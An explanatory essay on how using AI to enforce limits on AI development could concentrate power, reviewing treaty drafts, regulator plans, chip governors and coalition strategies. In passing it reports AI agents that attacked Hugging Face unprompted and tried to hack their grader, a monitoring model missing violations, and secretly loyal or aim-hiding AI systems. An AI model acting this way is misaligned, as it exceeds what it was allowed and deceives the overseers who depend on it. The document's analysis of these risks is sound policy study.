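# Concentration of power from using AI to monitor and enforce limits on AI development

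## What it means to enforce AI development limits with AI, and why power comes into it

Development limits are rules on what AI anyone may build, such as a cap on the computation used to train a single system or a ban on certain kinds of research. People who propose such limits often expect AI systems to do much of the enforcing, because they think human inspectors could not monitor the world's data centers by themselves. Whoever runs those AI systems would gain the means to surveil and coerce others. This could lead to a concentration of power, in which a small group gains control that courts, voters, rivals or other states can no longer check.

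Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs, and an AI system looks for breaches by reading usage reports from the chips in large data centers. It flags a site where twenty thousand chips seem to be working on a single run far above the cap. The company that owns the site says the chips are only answering customers' queries. The reports roughly fit both explanations. Somebody has to decide whether to send inspectors, order the site to close, break into its computers and halt the work, or wait for better evidence. If the company is lying, the run may finish in the meantime. If it is telling the truth, the alarm was a false positive, and a shutdown would punish a company that broke no rule.

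### Four functions, and what AI could do in each

Enforcement in this case consists of four functions. Detecting means noticing the unusual site. Judging means working out whether the activity there breaks the rule. Deciding means choosing a response and having the authority to choose it. Disabling means making the project stop. An enforcement system is all the AI systems, people and institutions that perform these functions, and its operator is the person, company, state or body that runs it. One operator may hold all four functions, or separate bodies may hold them, as police, prosecutors and courts do in ordinary law.

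The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists much of this work in the essay *AI for AI safety*, which is about using AI labor (work that AI systems do in place of people) to keep AI development safe. In Carlsmith's scheme, safety depends on progress in making AI systems safe, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. AI labor could strengthen all three, and the uses listed under capability restraint closely resemble the work of an enforcement agency.

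For detecting violations, Carlsmith names on-chip monitoring, in which mechanisms in the chips record or report how they are being used, and inspection that is trustworthy and protects privacy. An AI inspector could in principle read a company's code and training records, report only whether the company had broken a limit, and then erase the rest. This could protect trade secrets better than using a human inspector, who can't forget them on request.

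AI systems could help judge a suspect model by testing it, assessing its developer's argument that it is safe, and forecasting what further training would produce. Current systems are unreliable at similar tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined how well OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviews transcripts of AI behavior. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts, and in 51 percent when it also saw the written reasoning of the AI under review. The second figure is more troubling for enforcement, because an inspector should do better with more access. The figures do not show whether Astra failed to see the violations or saw them and let them pass.

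Carlsmith's list gives AI its smallest role in deciding, where AI systems would advise, negotiate, and help design commitments that the parties can verify. But Carlsmith also holds that, in the limit and with enough trust, AI labor could replace all human labor, so there is no technical reason that a person must make the decision. Even a rule requiring a person to decide may not achieve much, because an official who has an hour to consider a long AI-written finding, while a forbidden training run may be nearing its end, may well sign it without checking it properly.

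AI could help disable dangerous projects by supporting export controls and domestic regulation, by carrying out cyber operations that shut the projects down, or by serving in the militaries that would enforce limits by force. These uses give the operator very different amounts of power. A better-drafted export rule gives its author little power over anyone's computers, but a tool that can break into a well-defended data center and stop its work can probably break into many other systems.

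### Why anyone wants limits

The case for building these enforcement systems starts from misalignment risk, the risk that advanced AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and escapes human control. During a test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, which were unrelated to their task, and that they also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar group that is more capable and no better aligned could take over much of the internet.

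A second reason is speed. AI systems increasingly do the work of building their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Faisal also quotes the AI Security Institute's directors as telling the British prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If the directors are right, developers could build systems they cannot control before anyone knows how to distinguish them from systems they can. Limits would give people more time to learn how to do that.

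The timing of limits on AI development affects how much power their enforcer would have. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Carlsmith likewise sees a "sweet spot" for restraint, when AI systems are strong enough to transform safety work but cannot yet overpower humanity, though he grants that practicing restraint earlier might make it easier later. On this view, the limits would be strictest when the permitted systems are already powerful. Enforcement would presumably rely on those same systems, so its operator would control them from the first day.

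### What changes when the enforcers are AI systems

A human inspectorate has built-in limits. Its staff need rest and can visit only so many sites, and any of them may refuse an order, talk to a newspaper or go on strike. An official who wants to use the inspectorate against a political enemy has to find people willing to do it and trust them to keep quiet.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, explains why AI labor would weaken such limits. It estimates that by 2030 a leading AI project could run one to ten billion copies of a system as able as a human worker, each working around the clock and together doing the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This is a rough estimate that assumes AI uses computation as efficiently as the human brain. Elsewhere the report says only "millions or billions" of copies. But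 even a thousandth of the low figure would give an enforcement body the equivalent of five million staff, enough that it would not have to choose which sites to look at.

Their central argument concerns rulers' need for consent. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a population to keep the economy going, and this dependence has spread power through society even against rulers' wishes. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic regime amid widespread discontent, because the country could not function without the people who had stopped cooperating. Davidson argues that a ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace such people.

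AI enforcers would not necessarily obey every order. Developers can train them to refuse unlawful ones, and Forethought recommends that they do. But that refusal would depend on someone choosing to train it in and on nobody removing it later, whereas human staff bring their own reluctance to the job. AI systems may also disobey for reasons of their own, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, but that kind of disobedience does not protect the people a bad order would harm.

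### Three risk factors in an enforcement body

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways advanced AI would make a coup against a government easier, and each has a counterpart in a body that enforces limits on AI development.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. In one scenario in the Forethought report, a military buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first when they conflict. An enforcement agency's AI could just as easily have the same flaw. If the agency's director ordered it to disable a government critic's data center without any finding of a violation, human staff might refuse or leak the order. An AI workforce with unclear instructions may comply, and few people outside the director's office would have reason to suspect that the shutdown was not routine.

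Another risk is secret loyalty, a disposition that someone deliberately builds into an AI system, without disclosing it, to advance a particular actor's interests. The paper's main concern is that the heads of AI companies could direct their AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would then pass it on. Enforcement adds a further problem, because the firms able to supply a first-rate enforcement system are likely to be the firms it polices. A supplier could profit from a hidden loyalty without staging a coup if the system overlooked the supplier's own training runs and was a little quick to flag a competitor's. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them, though this does not show how well such dispositions would survive serious auditing.

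The third factor, exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities, fits an enforcement body most closely. Development limits exist to stop people from building the strongest systems. If the enforcers need stronger systems than the ones they police, whoever operates those systems will want an exemption, and their lead over everyone else will then rest on law as well as skill. Cyber offence also appears on both lists. Carlsmith treats it as a way to shut down dangerous projects, while Forethought counts it among the capabilities that enable coups, because a group that could hack a state's autonomous weapons could turn them on the state. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". Misalignment is the obvious candidate for such a risk, so the exception could allow the kind of body that Forethought's argument gives reason to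 fear.

Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson told Filan that a military coup succeeds by creating a shared expectation that it has already succeeded. If just 10 percent of an enforcement system were secretly loyal to one faction, that could be enough, provided the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for the appealing safeguard of building enforcement systems that stop acting whenever there is doubt about who has authority over them, because their inaction would help any faction whose systems kept acting.

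The argument only partly applies to an agency that enforces AI limits. Davidson and colleagues are describing AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and their first two factors also require that it be deployed in institutions such as governments and armies. If an agency automated its inspectors, the country's judges, soldiers and civil servants would keep their jobs, and the agency's director would still need their cooperation for most purposes. The comparison with a coup becomes much stronger once the agency can disable targets by cyberattack or by force. Limits may also reduce the danger, since Forethought considers it significantly higher when a single project is far ahead, and a cap that kept several developers level would prevent such a lead.

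### The proposals of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the people in a position to impose limits on AI development began to propose them. In September, Amodei called for slowing development in three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. A second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It also says AI systems will likely be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, which is an early form of the idea of using AI to enforce limits.

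OpenAI followed on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI favors measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman also credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Common limits could erode that benefit, depending on who administers them.

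Anthropic's answer on December 4 dealt mainly with that measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published the company's figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but objected that the score reflects only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable. A company can report this score, so it is relatively easy to collect, but enforcing a limit that also covered reinforcement learning would require inspectors to see much more of what goes on inside the company.

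The British government also plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Two of the compact's four guardrails are that people can step in when AI goes wrong and that independent experts check how developers manage risks.

Most of this concerns detecting and judging, and the proposals give little detail about what comes after. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki originally proposed the idea as a set of commitments that laboratories would adopt individually. The British announcement names no body that could halt a project.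 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published twelve days earlier, lists "power to stop" among gaps in regulation.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) had already challenged Amodei on this point, asking whether the industry should police itself when the company proposing the slowdown is winning the race. Advocates of an international halt instead want states to jointly hold the power to stop AI development, and have drafted a treaty to that effect.

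## The case for a jointly enforced international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Governments would register the world's AI chips, monitor their use, ban some kinds of research and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They admit that governments could abuse parts of the plan, but think racing to build more capable AI is more dangerous.

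### Why they accept such powers

They fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They think humanity could probably survive the harms people might do with AI as a tool, including mass unemployment, war and police states. But a misaligned superintelligence could permanently end human control, and plausibly human life.

They doubt that developers will learn to align such a system before building one, but their argument doesn't require certainty. They say even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt, because governments already impose strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything. The survey shows that the worry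 is common among experts, but not that they can estimate the probability well.

A halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. So the enforcers would need power over countries that never agreed to the halt.

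Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that a jointly enforced halt is feasible for now. Miotti notes that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds, and that satellites can see the largest data centers. Miotti wants to act soon because better algorithms and more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Political support ranges from Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

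### What governments would limit

The draft's main limit is on the compute used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Size of training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval, approved methods only, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions the treaty's technical body may grant |
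| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The cap on training compute is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another as large without an exception. Anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This spares enforcers from proving intent, but it also treats a careless company the same as a reckless one.

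To enforce the cap, governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility, though its owner could keep it. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so smaller clusters seem fairly safe to leave alone. Each government would have 120 days to locate and register its clusters, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. That deadline looks too short, because the paper's own timetable, in an appendix, allows up to two years for finding clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center.

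Once the chips were in place, inspectors would check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power and rerunning declared work. If the technical body could not be sure enough that a site was complying, the site's chips would have to be switched off. The company in the earlier example could therefore lose the use of its site without anyone showing that it had done wrong. The draft also lists an option that would let the treaty's governing council disable chips remotely.

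Limits on chips would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable AI with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. So governments would also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The ban would cover doing, funding, teaching and publishing such work. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring practicable, though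 unpleasant for the people monitored.

The drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep the ban narrow. But officials would decide what the ban covered and could change its scope as the field changed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a follow-up on how to check compliance with such a ban, leaves open what it should cover. The power to restrict research may be the easiest of the draft's powers to abuse, since a government could silence a researcher just by interpreting the rule broadly.

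### Who inspects and who decides

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first and perhaps only members. It would act by consensus, so either country could block any proposal. A technical body under a director-general would run the inspections and maintain the detailed rules. The Council would appoint the director-general for four years and could dismiss them at any time. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds or the boundaries of banned research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

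Training runs in the monitored range would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data, and the body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Each government would also run its own intelligence operations to check on the other.

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, and the other would have five days to give one. The Council could then order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. No country would have to accept more than twenty of these a year. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the violator surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

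Under the consensus rule, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself, but any other country could face either if the two agreed. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying that it reflects who has power over AI and that a small council can adapt quickly.

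The mutual veto is still the draft's best protection against a single operator taking over the enforcement system. Neither government could turn the Council against the other, and the two rivals would have good reason to expose each other's cheating. The veto gives much less protection to smaller countries, or to American or Chinese citizens whose government misused the rules at home.

### Protective actions

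The Council would not control the strongest powers in the draft. A member with credible evidence that anyone was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or was about to, could take "protective actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The target could be a member or a country that had never signed. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

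The draft surrounds this power with conditions:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must come after sanctions and diplomacy unless time is short.
- The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It may not use the action to seize territory, change a regime or take resources.
- It must stop once the threat has gone, and the Council reviews what it did.

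But the attacker would not need permission, and the review would come afterwards. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto a finding that it had acted improperly. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and that clear rules deter violators and make abuse easier to recognize. This is a reasonable defense of writing the rules down, but it implies that they could do little to restrain a superpower.

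As precedents, they cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says only that states have done similar things before, which does not make the proposal normal or easy. Miotti's version of the treaty is milder, and lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as possible responses to outsiders who try to build superintelligence.

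Leaving the treaty would not free a country from any of this. It would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it resumed forbidden work. The authors mention a stronger deterrent that they left out, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

### The authors' answer on abuse

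Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers for authoritarian ends. Their main answer is that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and they might keep that control permanently. A halt would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this.

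This answer is hard to reconcile with the opening argument, which treats misalignment as the worst danger because humanity could probably recover from the others. If a few people could hold power permanently, extreme concentration of power may be as hard to recover from as misalignment, and a treaty that made it more likely would carry the same kind of risk it was meant to prevent. A halt is still preferable if the treaty's powers are much weaker than a superintelligence's, which seems likely at first. This becomes less certain the longer the halt lasts. The treaty has no end date, and the Council would decide when to relax it.

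As domestic safeguards, the authors suggest shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and transparency, but they leave the details to governments. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. This is better evidence that a state can acquire such powers than that the powers are safe. The treaty text contains some firmer protections. Inspectors could not take data away from a training site, and the technical body would log its staff's access to the data. Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum, and contracts that forbade them to speak would be void. An engineer who saw inspectors covering up for a favored company could therefore report it abroad, if the engineer could leave the country.

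The draft would also avoid some of the dangers of AI enforcers, because it relies mainly on human inspectors, cameras and hardware, and because an early halt would prevent anyone, including the operator, from having the strongest AI. This advantage has since weakened. The draft assumes that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors would only need to watch for new training. It warns that once AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, by more invasive means. Anthropic now credits enough of its own research to AI to suggest that this point is close. A halt starting now would probably need a larger enforcement system than the draft describes, with AI doing more of the monitoring.

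### *A Narrow Path* and China's regulators

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, starts from the same fear but gives more of the work to national regulators. Its first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Later phases would build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, and then develop a science of controllable AI. The plan calls for countries to coordinate their response because it would be dangerous for one country to impose it on the rest.

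In its briefings for governments, ControlAI proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that would license the developers of advanced models. The regulators would prohibit AI that improves other AI or escapes its environment, and could stop training runs, revoke licenses and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. In an emergency, the regulator would call on the developer or its compute provider to shut a model down. One commenter on the plan objected that a company might hesitate to do something so costly, and suggested letting the regulator shut the model down itself and allowing companies to sue if it did so needlessly. This would make shutdowns faster, but it would also concentrate more power in one office, and companies could seek a remedy in court only after the shutdown.

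All of this assumes that regulators can act against the wishes of their own government, which may not be possible in China. Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party, and national leaders and local officials can press them to favor a company. A regulator might at first overlook one under-reported training run and eventually shield a laboratory close to superintelligence. Local officials have resisted national rules before. Between 2013 and 2017, governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling air-quality monitors, until Beijing sent inspection teams.

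One reply is to require competence and outside checks instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry is a possible model, since international inspectors work there alongside two Chinese agencies that are both inside Party-led ministries. Such an arrangement could show other countries that China was keeping to the limits. It would not stop the Party from using the licensing system against a company or researcher it disliked, and stronger central supervision might make that easier. The MIRI draft avoids the original objection because it does not require domestic agencies to be independent, but it has the same weakness in protecting people inside China.

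### Aguirre's hardware limits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to avoid much of this apparatus by building the limits into the chips. His *How to not build AGI*, published by Keep The Future Human, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the compute that goes into any model's output, a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit for training. A second cap, of 10^20 FLOP per second, would limit how fast a model could run, to about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Chips could report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a "governor" kept renewing their license. Aguirre says this would not require "privacy-shattering surveillance", because only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate and the chips would not have to reveal anyone's data or models. But he concedes that as chips got faster, the rules would cover ever smaller clusters, and that better algorithms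 might require a lower cap.

Aguirre treats concentration of power as a danger in its own right. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes the halt as the first remedy, because superintelligence would concentrate power in the company or government that controlled it, or in the AI itself. Aguirre doubts that freely releasing models would help much, because users can remove the models' safety measures and because a few companies still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. The other remedies are publicly owned AI, payment to people whose data is used to train AI, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

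These measures would spread the benefits of the AI that remained legal, and might keep its developers from becoming too powerful. They would do little to limit the governor's power to switch off a company's or a country's AI by declining to renew a license. Aguirre would let outsiders inspect the monitoring software, but that would only reveal what the governor could see. In Keep The Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure*, the US government asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training above the cap before it begins talks with other countries.

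## The case for enforcement by a leading coalition of states

Aguirre would have the United States limit its own companies first and then negotiate with other countries. Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner also want one side to move first, but they want a group of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and use it to set terms for everyone else. China would not have the veto it would have under the MIRI draft. The coalition would make China an offer, and its position would get worse the longer it refused.

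### The offer and the threat

Amodei called this the "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The coalition would secure the supply chain for AI, build powerful systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off not competing. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

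Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, proposed a similar bargain four months earlier in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, an American-led alliance makes its offer to China and other rivals once it is clearly going to win. It guarantees not to interfere in their affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them if they accept nonproliferation and safety rules. Another chapter, *IV. The Project*, adds that countries taking the deal would give up their own superintelligence projects, and the alliance would promise not to use its superintelligence offensively against them.

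Both authors borrow from nuclear diplomacy. Under Atoms for Peace, which began in the 1950s, the United States helped other countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes, and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty offered similar help to countries that gave up the bomb. Aschenbrenner says American military power ultimately underwrote this arrangement, and that no other approach has worked. But his bargain would require America's main rival to give up what America was keeping, which the treaty did not require of the Soviet Union.

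Amodei's more recent versions put more weight on gaining time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that denying chips to autocracies would slow them down for a few years, and that democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. He concedes in a footnote that the delay could not last much longer, because the autocracies would eventually make their own chips. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes something closer to a formal alliance. Members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. Less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would.

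Denying chips to outsiders requires much less surveillance than enforcing a worldwide halt, since the coalition can control what leaves its own factories without entering a Chinese data center. But denying chips only limits how much AI an outsider can build, not how safely they build it. Aschenbrenner's bargain would regulate safety too, so it would need inspections or spying. He also expects the United States to need tools to shut down rogue superintelligences created by other people's careless projects.

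The coalition's AI labor would supply much of the capacity needed for enforcement. Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" assigning 10 million of them to collecting and analyzing intelligence and another 10 million to military strategy. A government with that workforce would have most of an enforcement system, even if it had built the workforce for other purposes.

### Why they don't rely on a treaty

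Aschenbrenner thinks any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will realize that a lag of a few months could become permanent. It will therefore be tempted to cheat on a treaty and will expect others to do the same. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a world without nuclear weapons, where the first country to break the rules could overpower everyone else.

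In January 2026 Amodei argued more simply that AI is so valuable, and the means of enforcing an agreement so weak, that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop.

Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest against a treaty that countries sign when they are already close to superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft's low cap, a country that cheated would start further from superintelligence and inspectors would have more time to notice, so an early treaty would probably be more stable than a late one.

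Expecting betrayal can also help cause it. Carlsmith points out that two countries may both race because each assumes the other will, even if both would rather go slowly. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) similarly argues that the national-security framing of *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Amodei has since become somewhat more open to negotiating with authoritarian governments, and doing so is the last step of his September 2026 plan.

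### Whether someone will hold decisive power anyway

If one country will dominate the others through AI whatever anyone does, it makes sense to care mainly about which one. Aschenbrenner illustrates the danger of falling behind with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would do decades of military research in a few years. Amodei adds that recursive self-improvement might keep widening the leader's advantage.

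*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions this view. AI may be an input that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and knowledge, in which case governments could protect their military secrets without controlling the whole AI industry. A coalition that set out to dominate AI would then create a concentration of power that might not otherwise exist. The growing role of AI in AI research makes Amodei's worry about runaway leads more plausible, but a lead that grows quickly can still disappear if a rival steals the model.

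The strategy also needs a bigger lead than democracies may have. Aschenbrenner says that a two-year lead would leave time to deal with safety problems, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company could catch up with a paused United States in about six months, which is much closer to two months than to two years. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 no coalition of democracies had formed, the leading laboratories had not merged, and export controls had loosened.

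In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole approach as fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. At the very least, the approach has conflicting effects on misalignment risk, because the coalition has to build AI quickly to gain a lead and then slow down enough to use that lead for safety. Beating China will not help if the coalition loses control of its AI before it slows down.

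### Would a rival take the deal?

Aschenbrenner promises to leave autocrats alone, whereas Amodei hopes in his 2024 essay that a coalition with superior AI could get uncensored information into autocracies and help their citizens undermine repressive governments. In his January 2026 essay, he goes further and wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The Chinese leadership has little reason to stop competing with a coalition that hopes to bring it down. Amodei's coalition could drop that aim to make its offer more attractive, but it would then have to tolerate much of the repression it was partly meant to prevent.

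The timing of the offer makes its promise of noninterference harder to believe. Aschenbrenner would make the offer once the United States was clearly winning, when rivals would have few alternatives. But the United States would then also have the least need to keep its promise. A rival that expected this might prefer to sabotage American data centers before the lead became decisive. Aschenbrenner intends the deal partly to prevent such attacks.

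### Are accountable governments the safest enforcers?

Aschenbrenner mainly compares government with private companies. He writes that the American military could already seize power or kill almost every civilian in the country, but that laws, courts, norms and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept government power in check. By contrast, he says the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He thinks it would be reckless to let a chief executive command something as powerful as superintelligence, and safest to entrust it to a government with a proven chain of command.

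This is a good reason to prefer governments to companies, but it relies on checks that AI could remove. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a dictator's robotic army could be perfectly obedient and so end the risk of coups or popular rebellions. An elected president could have the same robots, and the generals' refusal, which Aschenbrenner counts among the safeguards of American democracy, would then matter much less.

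Other writers on government control of advanced AI think the existing checks need strengthening. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that traditional checks and balances were not designed for a superintelligence project, and recommends controls like those in the nuclear chain of command. Nuclear controls are good at stopping a rogue officer, but in the United States they leave the launch decision to the president alone. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, argues that new laws won't be enough to control an executive with superintelligence, and that legislatures and courts will need their own AI to oversee that executive.

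Amodei trusts democratic governments less than Aschenbrenner does. In the January essay, Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among those who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He adds that the safeguards that keep governments from turning on their own people are already eroding in some democracies.

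Amodei also has a commercial interest in the strategy. The Decoder reports that critics of the January essay point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Anthropic would be a natural supplier to the coalition's enforcers, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. This interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to judge how much power the coalition needs.

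### The people outside the coalition

Democratic accountability works largely because the people a government harms can punish it, but when a coalition enforces limits on nonmembers, those people are mostly foreigners. Suppose the coalition's AI wrongly concludes that a data center in a nonmember country is training a forbidden model, and the coalition disables the site with a cyberattack that also shuts down nearby hospitals. The people harmed can't vote out the officials responsible and may have no court in which to sue them. The coalition's own voters can remove those officials, but they have lost nothing and may approve of a government that takes no chances.

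Aschenbrenner's partial answer is that allies would restrain each other. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against anyone else without mutual consent. A similar rule for disabling AI projects would be a safeguard, since Britain or Japan could block an American attack. But allies that depended on American AI for their own defense might be reluctant to refuse. The agreement was also secret, and Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests requiring Senate confirmation for an AI project's key officials.

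Any later government would inherit the coalition's powers. Aschenbrenner says the United States will need a government project "regardless of the Administration", which means giving these tools to leaders nobody has chosen yet. Amodei's membership standards could help if they still applied after a country joined, but the June 2026 essay does not say who would decide that a member had broken them. The coalition could threaten a small member with losing its chips, but it could hardly do the same to the United States, which would probably be its strongest member and the one whose abuses mattered most.

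### The limits they would accept

Amodei's general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The two 2026 essays propose several specific limits:

- Governments should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people, and should lose the ability to buy citizens' data in bulk from private companies.
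- They should not use fully autonomous weapons at home, even for policing.
- Autonomous weapons used abroad should answer to courts, legislation and senior human officials. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, so that a handful of people could not command a drone army by themselves.
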